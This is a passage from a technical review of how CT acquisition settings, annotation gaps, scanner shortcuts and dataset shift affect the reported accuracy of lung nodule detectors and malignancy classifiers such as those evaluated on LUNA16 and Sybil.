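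Differences like these would affect even an ideal detector. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same problem for groups of people. It shows that the best possible model will generally perform differently in two groups whose cases differ, so a gap in performance doesn't prove that the model is flawed. Reweighting the cases to make the groups comparable can help, but it may fail if case selection has distorted the data. LIDC-IDRI's noise rule is this kind of selection because it excluded scans based on how visible their nodules were.

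### Nodules that the radiologists couldn't see

A third possible cause is the annotation. LIDC-IDRI's radiologists saw only the original cross-sections, without views from other directions, and any nodule they missed because the slices were thick is absent from the reference standard.

Thick slices could seem better than thin ones because sensitivity is calculated only from the nodules that radiologists mark. For example, two groups of patients might each have 100 similar nodules in total. In the group scanned with thin slices, the radiologists mark all 100 and the detector finds 80, so its sensitivity is 80%. In the group scanned with thick slices, 20 small nodules are not visible, so the radiologists mark only 80. The detector finds 68 of those, which is 12 fewer than in the first group, but its sensitivity is 85%.

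Narayanan and colleagues' groups fit this pattern, since the thick group had fewer nodules per scan and a higher score. If the thick scans had contained 1.40 nodules per scan, like the thin ones, the radiologists would have missed about 73 of 395 nodules. If the detector also missed all 73, adding them to the reference standard would lower its CPM on thick scans from 0.705 to about 0.57 and close about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups.

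However, this would require nearly a fifth of the nodules to have disappeared in 2.5 mm slices, which is unlikely because averaging at that thickness mainly affects the smallest nodules. Annotation probably explains at most part of the gap, though it could matter much more in a dataset with 5 mm slices.

The radiologists missed some nodules. Jacobs and colleagues found 45 of them. Setio and colleagues also had four new readers check 222 supposed false alarms from a combination of LUNA16 systems, set to produce one false alarm per four scans. At least three of the four readers accepted 69 of these as nodules of 3 mm or more, which meets LUNA16's rule for counting a nodule. Nearly a third of the false alarms at that setting were therefore arguably correct detections.

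Setio and colleagues explain that most of these nodules were small or hard to see, but neither group reports which slice thicknesses or kernels they came from. The LUNA16 organisers have published the additional nodules, so researchers could match them to the DICOM headers and check whether the radiologists missed more on thick-slice or noisy scans. The reference standard is known to be incomplete, but it is not yet known whether its gaps depend on the scan protocol.

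Studies with paired reconstructions can avoid this problem by using one reference standard for every version of a scan. Mao and colleagues did this with nodules that two radiologists had agreed on. They had no tissue diagnoses, so their standard still depended on what radiologists could see, but a nodule stayed in the count even if it wasn't visible in one version.

Uneven annotation can also hide a real drop in accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that Herakles is robust to slice thickness because it performed about equally well on scans above and below 2 mm. But the two groups contained different patients, and radiologists annotated each group on its own images. If thicker slices hid nodules from both Herakles and the radiologists, the scores could match even though Herakles missed more nodules on those slices.

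Jacobs and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that sharp kernels affect ISICAD, because they compared two systems. If the sharp-kernel scans simply had nodules that were harder to detect, Herakles should have done worse on them too, but its performance was fairly stable, so something about those scans affected ISICAD in particular. They suggest the reason is that ISICAD was trained on soft and standard kernels, which is plausible, but they didn't retrain it on sharp kernels to check.

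### GE scanners and chronic lung disease

Manufacturer comparisons have the same weakness. When Bodard and colleagues tested Median Technologies' system on 273 people, it did worse on GE scans. These scans were rare among the US participants and common among the Europeans, who all had the lung disease COPD. The AUC for cancer was 0.945 overall, 0.969 for the US participants and 0.874 for the Europeans.

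Bodard and colleagues blame COPD, which they describe as a known problem for such models, but they don't report a separate test of this explanation. A GE effect could produce the same pattern, since it would lower the European score more than the American one. Another difference between the groups could also produce it, such as how the researchers selected patients or which kernels the hospitals used.

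Comparing manufacturers within each group would help, because the gap should remain if GE scans are harder for the system and mostly disappear if COPD is responsible. But the AUCs would probably be too uncertain to settle the question, because the sample is small and only some participants had cancer. The Europeans came from a French screening study that supplied at most 134 people, and GE machines made 72% of their scans, so fewer than 40 had scans from other manufacturers. GE machines made 8% of the US scans, so even if all 273 participants had been American, only about 22 would have had GE scans.

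A larger sample can make this kind of check informative, as in this example from another field. *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) examined AI predictions from prenatal ultrasound scans. The groups with the largest errors had extreme pixel spacing (the distance between neighbouring pixels) and extreme intervals between scan and delivery. When each factor was adjusted for the other, pixel spacing had only a small association with error (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), while the interval had a much stronger one (+0.56). The apparent image problem was mostly due to the difficulty of predicting further ahead.

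## When the scanner predicts the diagnosis

A malignancy classifier can score well by recognising the scanner or its settings instead of the disease. This shortcut works only if the acquisition protocol is detectable in the pixels, correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, and correlates with it in the same way in the test set. CT datasets can easily meet all three conditions. Few studies have tested lung cancer models directly for this shortcut, and none seems to have found a model that relies on the scanner.

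### What the protocol alone can score

Suppose 70% of the malignant nodules in a test set and 30% of the benign ones come from protocol A, and the rest come from protocol B. A classifier that sees only the protocol gives every nodule from A the same high score and every nodule from B the same low one. For a randomly chosen malignant nodule and a randomly chosen benign one, there are three possible outcomes:

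- The malignant nodule is from A and the benign one from B (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs), so the order is right.
- Both are from the same protocol (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%), so they tie, which counts as half right.
- The malignant nodule is from B and the benign one from A (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), so the order is wrong.

The AUC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. In general, it is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, so a 60/40 split gives 0.60 and a 90/10 split gives 0.90.

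A real classifier would probably combine the protocol with signs of disease. The table compares two classifiers. The first uses only signs of disease and has an AUC of 0.80. The second also uses the protocol, giving it as much weight as the 70/30 link justifies. The calculation assumes that disease scores for malignant and benign nodules follow bell curves of equal width, and that the protocol doesn't affect the scores.

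| Share of malignant and benign test nodules from protocol A | Protocol only | Disease only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30%, as in training | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The shortcut raises the AUC by 0.05 on a test set with the same link between scanner and diagnosis, and lowers it by 0.05 on a balanced one. Researchers who had only the first test set would pick the classifier that does worse everywhere else in the table.

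### Recognising the protocol from the pixels

Simple measurements can reveal how a scan was reconstructed. Soliman measured four properties of small patches of tissue: noise, edge sharpness, the balance between fine and coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Together, these identified the reconstruction with an AUC of about 0.95 on real CT scans. On a test object, they separated filtered back-projection from iterative reconstruction with an AUC of 0.91 at the mildest iterative setting and 0.995 at best.

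Checking the kernel label in the header would have missed this difference, because all the test-object images had the same label. Soliman's conclusion that headers can't reveal this kind of variation goes too far, because the real scans had different kernel labels (B30f and B80f), and other header fields may record the use of iterative reconstruction.

The scanner itself can also affect image features. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes scans of one artificial body on several scanners. The features clustered by manufacturer and scanner model. In patients, differences in anatomy can hide such clusters, which may be why Pasini and colleagues found none among 91 people from LIDC-IDRI. But if the scanner predicts the label, a classifier can learn to use scanner differences that are too faint to form visible clusters.

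Large models trained on many kinds of CT scan may have the same problem. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that every model it tested performed near chance on a task based on retrieving similar scans. It suggests that the scanner, protocol and kernel can affect a model's measure of similarity more than clinical findings do. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't analyse how scanners and protocols were distributed in its data.

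### How protocol and diagnosis become linked

Doctors choose a protocol partly according to what they suspect. A healthy person in a screening programme gets a low-dose scan, while someone with a suspected tumour may get a standard-dose scan with a contrast agent. Huchthausen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Training Set Augmentation and Biology-Aware Harmonization Improve Radiomic Models*, give counts from one US hospital:

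| Radiologist's view at the time of the scan | Final diagnosis | Scans with contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious or malignant | Malignant | 132 of 189 (70%) |
| Suspicious or malignant | Benign | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| Benign, probably benign or indeterminate | 31 malignant, 75 benign | 26 of 106 (25%) |

Among the suspicious scans, contrast use alone would predict malignancy with an AUC of 0.60. Over all 331 scans, its AUC would be between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on which scans in the last row had contrast. Huchthausen and colleagues used the suspicious scans only for training and tested on the other 106, so the large group of cancers scanned with contrast couldn't directly inflate their test scores. They warn that a model trained on uncorrected data may seem to perform well because it has learned how often doctors use a protocol for each diagnosis.

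Referrals can link the scanner to the diagnosis even if each hospital scans all its patients in the same way. Suppose a cancer centre and a general hospital each supply 100 nodules, with 60 malignant at the cancer centre and 20 at the general hospital. The cancer centre then accounts for 75% of the malignant nodules and 33% of the benign ones. If the two hospitals use different scanners, a model could reach an AUC of 0.71 for malignancy by identifying the scanner alone.

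Scanner and diagnosis are most closely linked when the positive and negative cases come from different datasets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a brain MRI benchmark whose tumour-free images all came from one source and whose tumour images came from others. A classifier given only the file headers scored 0.959 at detecting tumours, where 0.5 is chance. A lung dataset that combined cancers from a hospital archive with benign nodules from a screening trial would have the same weakness.

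The paper also ran this test on a set of chest X-rays, where the header classifier scored 0.992 within the training data but 0.496 on the official test set. A model could easily learn a shortcut from those training images, but the shortcut wouldn't improve its score on the official test set.

### Malignancy labels in LIDC-IDRI

In LIDC-IDRI, the image can influence the label. Most nodules have no tissue diagnosis. Instead, each radiologist rated how likely a nodule was to be malignant from 1 to 5, and researchers often train and test classifiers on the average rating.

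Models can match these ratings very closely. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* (2018) reported an AUC of about 0.99 on more than 1,000 LIDC-IDRI nodules. That figure measures agreement with four radiologists, not with confirmed diagnoses. In Bodard and colleagues' study, radiologists had a mean AUC of 0.89 on 481 NLST patients whose cancer status was known. A model that copied those radiologists perfectly would have an AUC of 1 against their ratings but only about 0.89 against the diagnoses.

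A thick slice or a soft kernel can blur the spiky edge that makes a nodule look malignant, which can lead radiologists to rate it as less suspicious. Suppose they rate 60 of 100 nodules as suspicious on sharp-kernel images, but only 40 of 100 equally dangerous nodules on soft-kernel images. Sharp-kernel images would then account for 60% of the suspicious nodules and 40% of the others, so the kernel alone would predict the ratings with an AUC of 0.60.

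In this example, the link between kernel and label comes from the labelling, not the choice of patients. Any new test set labelled the same way would probably contain the same link, so a classifier that used the kernel would keep its advantage. It would lose that advantage only if it were tested against tissue diagnoses or long-term follow-up.

Comparing LIDC-IDRI's ratings with its DICOM headers would show whether ratings vary with kernel or slice thickness. It couldn't establish why, because scans with different settings come from different patients. Establishing the cause would require radiologists to rate the same nodules on paired reconstructions.

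### Why detectors are less exposed

A detector mainly has to tell nodules from blood vessels and scars in the same scan. Everything in a scan shares one protocol, so knowing the kernel doesn't help the detector pick out the nodules among that scan's candidates.

The protocol can still shift scores between scans. A FROC curve applies the same threshold to every scan, so a detector could gain by raising all its scores on the kinds of scan that tend to have more nodules. This gain would probably be tiny in LUNA16. In the two groups that Narayanan and colleagues used, 40% of the scans had 1.25 mm slices, and those scans contained 45% of the nodules. If false candidates are spread evenly over the scans, slice thickness alone would separate nodules from false candidates with an AUC of only about 0.52.

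Detectors lose this protection if developers take the nodules from one dataset and the false candidates from another. The second stage of the detector could then learn to recognise the dataset, just as a malignancy classifier could.

### Predicting the label from the header

*Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) summarises one of the clearest scanner shortcuts on record, which involves hip X-rays. A model could identify the scanner perfectly from the image. When researchers balanced the test cases so that fracture risk no longer varied with patient and hospital factors, the fracture predictions were no better than guessing. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for a lung-nodule classifier.

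Toufah and colleagues propose a less demanding check to run before training the diagnostic model. Developers first train a simple classifier on information that should be unrelated to disease, such as image dimensions or crude texture measurements. If it predicts the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.60 or more, they stop and investigate the dataset. For a dataset with two protocols, that threshold corresponds to a difference of 20 percentage points between the shares of malignant and benign cases scanned with a given protocol.

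Three of the six mammography datasets tested failed the check. In the public copy of one, image dimensions alone predicted the radiologists' category with a mean AUC of 0.979. Resizing every image to the same dimensions didn't solve the problem, because four texture measurements still reached 0.847.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Part of another collection passed on dimensions (0.500) and texture (0.581), but the serial number in the patient identifier predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993. An image model isn't given that number, but if the cases were collected in an order that follows the diagnosis, the model could use any image feature that changed during collection as a shortcut.

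The nearest equivalent for chest CT is in Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-CLIP*. They used 47,149 scans from CT-RATE, a public collection with labels for 18 findings, and trained simple classifiers to predict the findings from header fields:

| Header fields used | Mean AUC over 18 findings |
|---|---|
| Any one of seven acquisition fields | 0.502 to 0.542 |
| All seven (manufacturer, dose and tube settings, and scan geometry) | 0.593 |
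| 43 fields without restriction | 0.724 |

The result for 43 fields is close to the 0.731 that CT-CLIP, an image-based model, scored on the collection's validation scans. The two scores are only loosely comparable, because the header classifier was trained directly on the labelled findings and CT-CLIP was not. Luo and colleagues caution that unrestricted fields can reflect demographics and differences between institutions.

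The seven acquisition fields are the better guide to a scanner shortcut, and their 0.593 falls just below Toufah and colleagues' threshold. Even that result may partly reflect differences between patients, since scanners often use more radiation for larger people. But the seven fields don't include kernel or slice thickness, so the full link between scan settings and labels could be stronger. The average also covers many findings besides nodules, and none of the labels is a confirmed cancer diagnosis.

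### Tests on Sybil

The most direct tests are of Sybil, the lung cancer risk model that did equally well with standard and lung kernels. Simon and colleagues also compared slice thicknesses in 1,288 pairs of NLST reconstructions. Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.98 with 2 mm slices and 0.99 with 5 mm slices (p = 0.68).

These comparisons also test Sybil on matched protocols. Every scan in the standard-kernel group has a standard kernel, so kernel type couldn't help Sybil identify patients with cancer, but it still reached 0.98. The same is true of slice thickness in the 2 mm group. This is good evidence that Sybil's high score on NLST doesn't depend on detecting those settings. Dose and manufacturer could still vary within each group, although Sybil performed about equally well on Siemens and Toshiba scans.

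The settings can still shift Sybil's individual scores. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024) used the raw data from 169 low-dose scans to reconstruct each scan six ways, combining three kernels with two slice thicknesses. Sybil's risk scores varied between the versions. If a kernel raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking of scans made with that kernel stays the same. But in a dataset that mixes kernels, if scans from patients with cancer more often use that kernel, the same shift would raise the AUC, even if Sybil had never learned to associate the kernel with cancer.

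Researchers could use Simon and colleagues' pairs to measure this effect. They would calculate one AUC using standard-kernel scores for people with cancer and lung-kernel scores for people without it, then a second AUC with the kernels swapped. If the two AUCs differed widely, Sybil's results on datasets with mixed kernels would depend heavily on how the kernels were distributed between the two groups.

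*Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) offers a rougher kind of matching in a hospital cohort. Sybil had an AUC of 0.666 on the cohort, which included 167 patients scanned with contrast, and 0.678 on the 121 patients scanned without it, so mixing the two kinds of scan made little difference. But Sybil was developed on scans without contrast and could not have learned contrast as a shortcut, so the study mainly tests whether unfamiliar scans lowered its score.

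Experiments on other models show that reconstruction can affect a classifier even when it doesn't predict the diagnosis. *Convolution kernel and iterative reconstruction affect the diagnostic performance*, from 2019, reconstructed 215 lung cancers in six ways and trained models to tell their subtypes apart. Every cancer appeared in all six versions, so the setting couldn't predict the subtype. In the first two of its three experiments, eight comparisons between settings showed significant differences for deep learning and none did for radiomic features, though the test set had only 44 nodules. *Applying a CT texture analysis model trained with deep‐learning reconstruction images*, published by Wang, Xu and colleagues in 2022, reported that a model for telling benign from malignant nodules lost some accuracy on an older type of reconstruction. Unfamiliar texture alone could explain that loss.

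Sybil sometimes uses cues unrelated to cancer. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to replace parts of a scan with realistic substitutes and measured how the predicted risk changed. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. In another scan, the region that most influenced the prediction contained what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

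This audit couldn't detect a scanner shortcut, because kernel and noise affect the whole image and remain when a small region is replaced, but its results are compatible with one. For many confirmed cancers in LUNA25, replacing the nodules with healthy tissue barely lowered Sybil's estimate, so most of the predicted risk came from the rest of the scan. Some of this background risk is probably legitimate, since emphysema and age are real risk factors and the background risk tended to rise with age. Repeating the audit on paired reconstructions would help to separate legitimate risk from scanner effects, because any change in background risk between two versions of the same scan would have to come from the settings.

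## Testing on familiar scanners and on new datasets

LUNA16 tests detectors on new patients, but with the same scanners and protocols as in the training scans. Detectors trained on LUNA16 score much lower on other datasets. Unfamiliar scanners can't fully explain the drop, because on some of those datasets even detectors trained on scans from the same source score low.

### Ten-fold cross-validation

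LUNA16 uses the same 888 scans for training and testing. To keep the two apart, Setio and colleagues randomly divided the scans by patient into ten equal subsets of about 89. A team that trains on LUNA16 has to follow these steps:

1. Set aside subset 1 and train a model on the other nine subsets, about 799 scans.
2. Run the model on subset 1 and save its marks.
3. Do the same for each of the other subsets, starting with a fresh model each time.
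4. Merge the ten sets of marks and calculate one FROC curve and one CPM for all 888 scans.

Each model is tested only on patients it wasn't trained on. The CPM measures ten models trained with the same method, so anyone who wants to use the detector elsewhere has to pick one of them or train another.

A random split also spreads the scanners over the subsets. Each subset should have about 66 GE scans and 15 Siemens scans, which leaves hundreds of GE scans and over a hundred Siemens scans in the other nine. Toshiba has only five scans, but when a model is tested on one of them, the chance that it trained on none of the other four is about 1 in 10,000.

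Setio and colleagues warn that results may be biased upward because the training and test scans share institutions, scanners and protocols. They add that most, if not all, earlier studies had the same potential bias.

Setio and colleagues also discuss the risk of tuning. LUNA16's annotations are public, so a team could try many designs and keep the one that scores best on these scans. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because the team chooses the design using the full dataset. Setio and colleagues argue that the risk is somewhat reduced because LIDC-IDRI is large and has many sources, which is reasonable, since a design that suits only one scanner would gain little. But having many sources doesn't remove the bias from shared sources, because nearly all of them appear in both training and test scans. The paper recommends further validation on a completely independent dataset.

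### Suspect scores in 2017

The organisers stopped accepting most submissions because of a different problem. In LUNA16's *Announcement* (1 September 2017), they explain that quite a few recent scores seemed "too good to be true" and that teams sometimes made mistakes in cross-validation, probably by accident. From then on, they accepted only submissions that came with a full scientific article.

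One team had already withdrawn an excellent result because its software didn't reset the network properly between rounds. In round 1, a network trains on subsets 2 to 10. Without a proper reset, it has already been trained on the answers for subset 2 when it is tested on that subset in round 2. The same applies to every later round, so up to 90% of the scans could be affected.

The organisers looked for such mistakes by using known errors in the reference standard. Some locations on the candidate list are labelled as false but are really nodules, and a good detector should score at least some of them as suspicious. If a submission with very good results gave them extremely low scores, the organisers suspected a mistake, because a model that had memorised the labels would score them that way.

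A team can fix such a mistake by correcting its code. But even when cross-validation is done correctly, the training and test scans still come from the same scanners, and measuring the effect of this overlap requires a different test. LUNA16's organisers suggested a new competition with secret test scans, and its successor, LUNA25, has a hidden test set, according to LUNA25's *Reader Study* page.

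### Detectors trained on LUNA16 and tested elsewhere

The Duke benchmark, *Reproducible Benchmarking for Lung Nodule Detection and Malignancy Classification* (Tushar, Wang and colleagues, 2024; latest version February 2026; formerly titled *AI in Lung Health*), compares detectors trained on different datasets. On NLST scans, the detector trained on Duke data found 72% of nodules at two false alarms per scan, and the one trained on LUNA16 found 64% (p < 0.001). Neither detector had been trained on NLST scans.

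Both detectors were tested on the same NLST nodules, so the test patients and annotations can't explain the gap. But the training sets differed in several ways. Duke's scans are all low-dose, like NLST's, while LUNA16's are mixed. Duke's dataset is also larger and was annotated under different rules. The result suggests that Duke is the better training set for NLST, but it doesn't establish that scanners or settings are the reason.

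Tushar and Lo (2026), in *Tri-Reader*, tested a LUNA16-trained detector on scans from Duke, Portugal and China. The detector was a RetinaNet, the type of network Soliman used, and came from one round of ten-fold cross-validation. They compared it with their own system, Tri-Reader, which combines two RetinaNets with two malignancy classifiers. Tri-Reader's RetinaNets were trained on simulated scans and on scans from Duke, LUNA16 and LUNA25.

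| Test set | Scans | Reference nodules | CPM, LUNA16-trained detector | CPM, Tri-Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, public test set | 198 | 294 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Duke, private test set | 419 | 651 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LNDb (Portugal) | 155 | 377 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| IMD-CT (five centres in China) | 2,032 | 2,032 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

These scores are far below typical LUNA16 scores. Even in 2016, the leading system in LUNA16's detection track had a CPM of 0.811. But Tri-Reader had trained on Duke scans and still scored only about 0.6 on Duke's test sets. Its lead over the LUNA16-trained detector was also larger on the Chinese scans (0.10) than on the Duke scans (0.05 and 0.06), although none of its training scans came from China. If training on scans from the same scanners were its main advantage, its lead should have been largest on the Duke scans. This is only indirect evidence, because Tri-Reader's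 extra stages also affect its scores.

A London screening study is a clearer example of low scores on familiar scans. In *Exploring Fairness in State-of-the-Art Pulmonary Nodule Detection Algorithms*, McCabe, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used 5,290 scans from the SUMMIT study to train and test two detector designs that had done very well on LUNA16. One was the MONAI RetinaNet, which Tushar and Lo trained on LUNA16. Trained and tested on SUMMIT, it had CPMs between 0.47 and 0.60, depending on the patients' sex and ethnic group. The LUNA16-trained version scored in about the same range on Duke's unfamiliar scans. The two datasets have different nodules and annotations, so unfamiliarity may still have lowered the Duke scores, but a CPM of 0.55 on a new dataset isn't by itself a sign of a scanner problem.

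Tushar and colleagues report that their best classifier design predicted malignancy with AUCs of 0.71 on Duke, 0.90 on LUNA16, 0.81 on NLST and 0.80 on LUNA25. The score was lowest on Duke, the dataset they used for development, so unfamiliar scans can't explain the pattern. Differences in the labels probably explain part of it. LUNA16's malignancy labels are radiologists' ratings, which models can match very closely, while Duke's and LUNA25's come from tissue diagnoses and follow-up.

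### Two Dutch hospitals

Hendrix et al. (2023), in *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules*, used the same annotation and scoring rules at two hospitals with very different scans. They trained a detector on LUNA16 plus 602 scans from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, then tested it on 100 later Radboud scans and 100 from Jeroen Bosch Hospital, which had supplied no training scans.

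Each set had 25 patients with early lung cancer, 25 with metastases, 25 with benign nodules larger than 5 mm, and 25 with smaller benign nodules or none. The same five radiologists annotated both sets, and a nodule counted if at least three of them marked it. Scoring used LUNA16's scripts and, like LUNA16, ignored marks on findings that fewer than three radiologists accepted.

Canon scanners produced 87 of the Radboud scans, and the slices averaged 0.67 mm thick. Siemens scanners produced 98 of the Jeroen Bosch scans, and the slices averaged 2.47 mm. The table gives the CPM for all nodules and the number found at one false alarm per scan. The row for small nodules is calculated by subtraction.

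| | Radboud (familiar) | Jeroen Bosch (new) |
|---|---|---|
| CPM | 0.854 | 0.876 |
| All nodules found | 290 of 319 (90.9%) | 280 of 303 (92.4%) |
| Nodules of 5 mm or more | 172 of 188 (91.5%) | 203 of 215 (94.4%) |
| Nodules of 3 to 5 mm | 118 of 131 (90.1%) | 77 of 88 (87.5%) |

The detector did at least as well at the new hospital, which is encouraging, but the equipment there was less new to it than the hospital itself. LUNA16 has 148 Siemens scans, and Hendrix and colleagues also randomly thickened slices to as much as 3 mm during training.

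The study does not report results by slice thickness, and comparing the hospitals is a poor substitute because their patients differ. The detector found a slightly smaller share of small nodules on Jeroen Bosch's thicker slices, as expected from partial-volume averaging, but the difference is only two or three nodules.

Radiologists may also have missed small nodules on thick slices. They marked 43 fewer nodules of 3 to 5 mm at Jeroen Bosch than at Radboud. If thick slices had caused both the radiologists and the detector to miss 43 nodules at Jeroen Bosch, the detector's true sensitivity there would be 81% instead of 92%. That is an extreme case, and the Jeroen Bosch patients may have had fewer small nodules.

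The CPM also doesn't reflect the change in the detector's scores between hospitals. To average one false alarm per scan, Hendrix and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.647 for Radboud and 0.573 for Jeroen Bosch. A hospital normally runs a product at a fixed threshold. With Radboud's threshold, Jeroen Bosch would have had fewer false alarms but might also have missed more nodules. FROC analysis uses separate thresholds for each dataset, so two hospitals can have nearly the same CPM even if the product behaves differently at each.

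The drop between LUNA16 and Radboud was much larger. An earlier version of the system had a CPM of 0.945 in ten-fold cross-validation on LUNA16. After further training on Radboud scans, the system scored 0.854 at Radboud. The training scans included scans from all three Canon scanner models that produced most of the test scans, so unfamiliar scanners probably don't explain the drop.

### What goes into a drop

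A change of dataset usually changes several things at once:

| Comparison | Scanners and settings | Patients and nodules | Annotation rules | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA16 to Radboud | Different, but in the training data | Different | Different | Same |
| Radboud to Jeroen Bosch | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| LUNA16 to Duke, Portugal or China | Different | Different | Different | Same false-alarm rates |

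Nodule size alone can have a large effect on reported accuracy. At Radboud, leaving out nodules smaller than 5 mm raises the same detector's CPM on the same scans from 0.854 to 0.907. Accuracy also varied with diagnosis at Radboud, where the CPM was 0.915 for primary cancers and 0.839 for metastases, probably because the metastases were much smaller. In the Chinese dataset, Tri-Reader missed 5.8% of malignant nodules and 15.2% of benign ones, so its sensitivity would be lower at a hospital with a larger share of benign nodules, even if the scanners were identical.

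Annotation can lower a score by including harder-to-find nodules in the reference set or by causing correct detections to count as false alarms. The Portuguese dataset includes nodules that only one radiologist marked, which LUNA16 would ignore. Tri-Reader gave these an average confidence score of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the 32 nodules that all three readers marked.

The Chinese dataset has exactly one reference nodule per scan. Many of the patients probably had others, and AI marks on those would count as false alarms unless the scoring excluded them. Even the Dutch panel seems to have missed some nodules. When a radiologist checked 50 of the false alarms from the two hospitals, about half looked like nodules that the panel had overlooked or dismissed.

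Scoring rules may matter less than annotation for a strong detector. Without LUNA16's rule for ignoring minor findings, Herakles would have had a little more than twice as many false alarms. If a detector's false alarms doubled, its sensitivity at one false alarm per scan would fall to its current level at half a false alarm per scan. That doubling would lower the Hendrix system's CPM on LUNA16 from 0.945 to about 0.92, assuming the system finds about 80% of nodules at one false alarm per 16 scans. A weaker detector would probably lose more, because its sensitivity depends more on how many false alarms the test allows.

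Subtracting these effects from the total drop does not isolate the effect of scanners, because the effects overlap. For example, a dataset with more lenient annotation rules also tends to have smaller and fainter nodules. The effects can also cancel out. Jeroen Bosch had larger nodules than Radboud, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy from its thicker slices. The accuracy gap between two datasets can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of acquisition, or go in the opposite direction.

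Studying scanner effects in one group of patients avoids some of these problems, but the results can still be hard to interpret. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence models for pulmonary nodule classification* (2025) tested two malignancy models on the same patients. Slice thickness was linked to correct answers for one model (p = 0.02) but not the other, and thickness had no clear effect for either model in a regression (p = 0.60 and p = 0.23). The paper compared six factors for each model. If those 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46% even if no factor mattered.

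### Leaving out a manufacturer

A better test compares two models on the same scans from one manufacturer, when only one of the models was trained on that manufacturer's scans. Because the test uses the same patients, annotations and scoring for both models, these can't explain a difference in their results.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, did this for malignancy ratings in LIDC-IDRI. They divided the nodules into those scanned on GE machines and those scanned on other makes, and kept only nodules with the lowest or highest rating. Within each group, they used two-thirds of the patients for training, one-sixth for tuning and one-sixth for testing. They trained a separate model on each group, tested both models on both groups, and repeated everything ten times. These are the average AUCs:

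| | Tested on GE scans | Tested on other makes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on GE scans | 0.932 | 0.900 |
| Trained on other makes | 0.895 | 0.943 |

Guo and colleagues calculate the drop along each row, which is 0.032 for the GE-trained model and 0.048 for the model trained on other makes. But each row compares different nodules, and one group may be easier than the other. Comparing down a column keeps the nodules the same. On GE scans, the model trained on other makes scored 0.037 lower than the GE-trained model, while on scans from other makes the GE-trained model scored 0.043 lower.

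Training-set size might explain the first gap. GE machines produced about two-thirds of LIDC-IDRI's scans, so the GE-trained model probably had more data. Training-set size can't easily explain the second gap, where the model with more data did worse. Both gaps are uncertain because the AUCs varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations from 0.022 to 0.071.

The results suggest that an unfamiliar manufacturer has a modest effect, perhaps 0.04 in AUC. Guo and colleagues found much larger average drops for MRI (0.097) than for CT (0.02 over four datasets), a difference they attribute to CT's more standardised settings. Their nodule test didn't involve detection, and it was easy because it left out every nodule with an intermediate rating. Manufacturer is linked to kernel in LIDC-IDRI, and probably to institution, so the scanners themselves may not cause the gaps.

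*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* describes a more complete design, using scans of an artificial body from 13 scanners. It holds back all the scans from one scanner for testing, trains on scans from one to 12 of the others, and repeats this for each scanner. For comparison, it also runs ordinary ten-fold cross-validation with different amounts of training data. When the amount of training data is the same, the difference between the two results estimates how much the model gains from training on scans from the test scanner.

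Researchers could adapt this design to LUNA16 by holding back the 148 Siemens scans, which should contain about 200 nodules, and training one detector on the 740 scans from other makes. For comparison, they would divide the Siemens scans into ten parts and test on each part in turn, after training on 740 scans that included the other nine parts (about 133 Siemens scans). Both tests would use the same nodules, rules and number of training scans, so a lower CPM for the first detector would be good evidence that training and testing on scans from the same sources raises LUNA16 scores.

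Siemens is the only practical manufacturer to leave out of training and use for testing. Leaving out GE would leave just 226 scans for training, and Philips and Toshiba have too few scans for a precise test. Leaving out Siemens would probably also leave out some institutions, so the test couldn't fully separate the effect of the manufacturer from that of the institution. Leaving out one institution at a time would be closer to what happens when a hospital adopts a detector, but LUNA16's files don't record which of the seven centres supplied each scan.

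## Making scans comparable and designing fairer test sets

When a dataset mixes scans from different protocols, researchers can process the images to look as if they all came from the same protocol, or choose test scans so that differences between protocols don't distort the score. Processing takes less effort because it works on existing scans, but it can't recover detail that a scan never recorded, and it can remove signs of disease along with the effects of the scanner.

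### Resampling to a common voxel size

Detection software works in voxels rather than millimetres, so the same nodule can appear to it in different shapes when slice spacing differs. A 5 mm nodule spans four slices at 1.25 mm spacing and two at 2.5 mm. Resampling gives every scan the same voxel size. Software averages neighbouring voxels to make them larger, and interpolates values between existing voxels to make them smaller.

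Interpolation adds voxels but no detail. For example, the 4 mm nodule of +50 HU that lies across the boundary between two 5 mm slices gives both slices a value of −490 HU at that spot. The slices beyond them contain only lung, at −850 HU. Linear interpolation can turn these values into a smooth stack of 1 mm slices, but none will be denser than −490 HU. A faint haze 10 mm deep would also give −490 HU in both slices, so no formula applied to these values could distinguish it from the small solid nodule.

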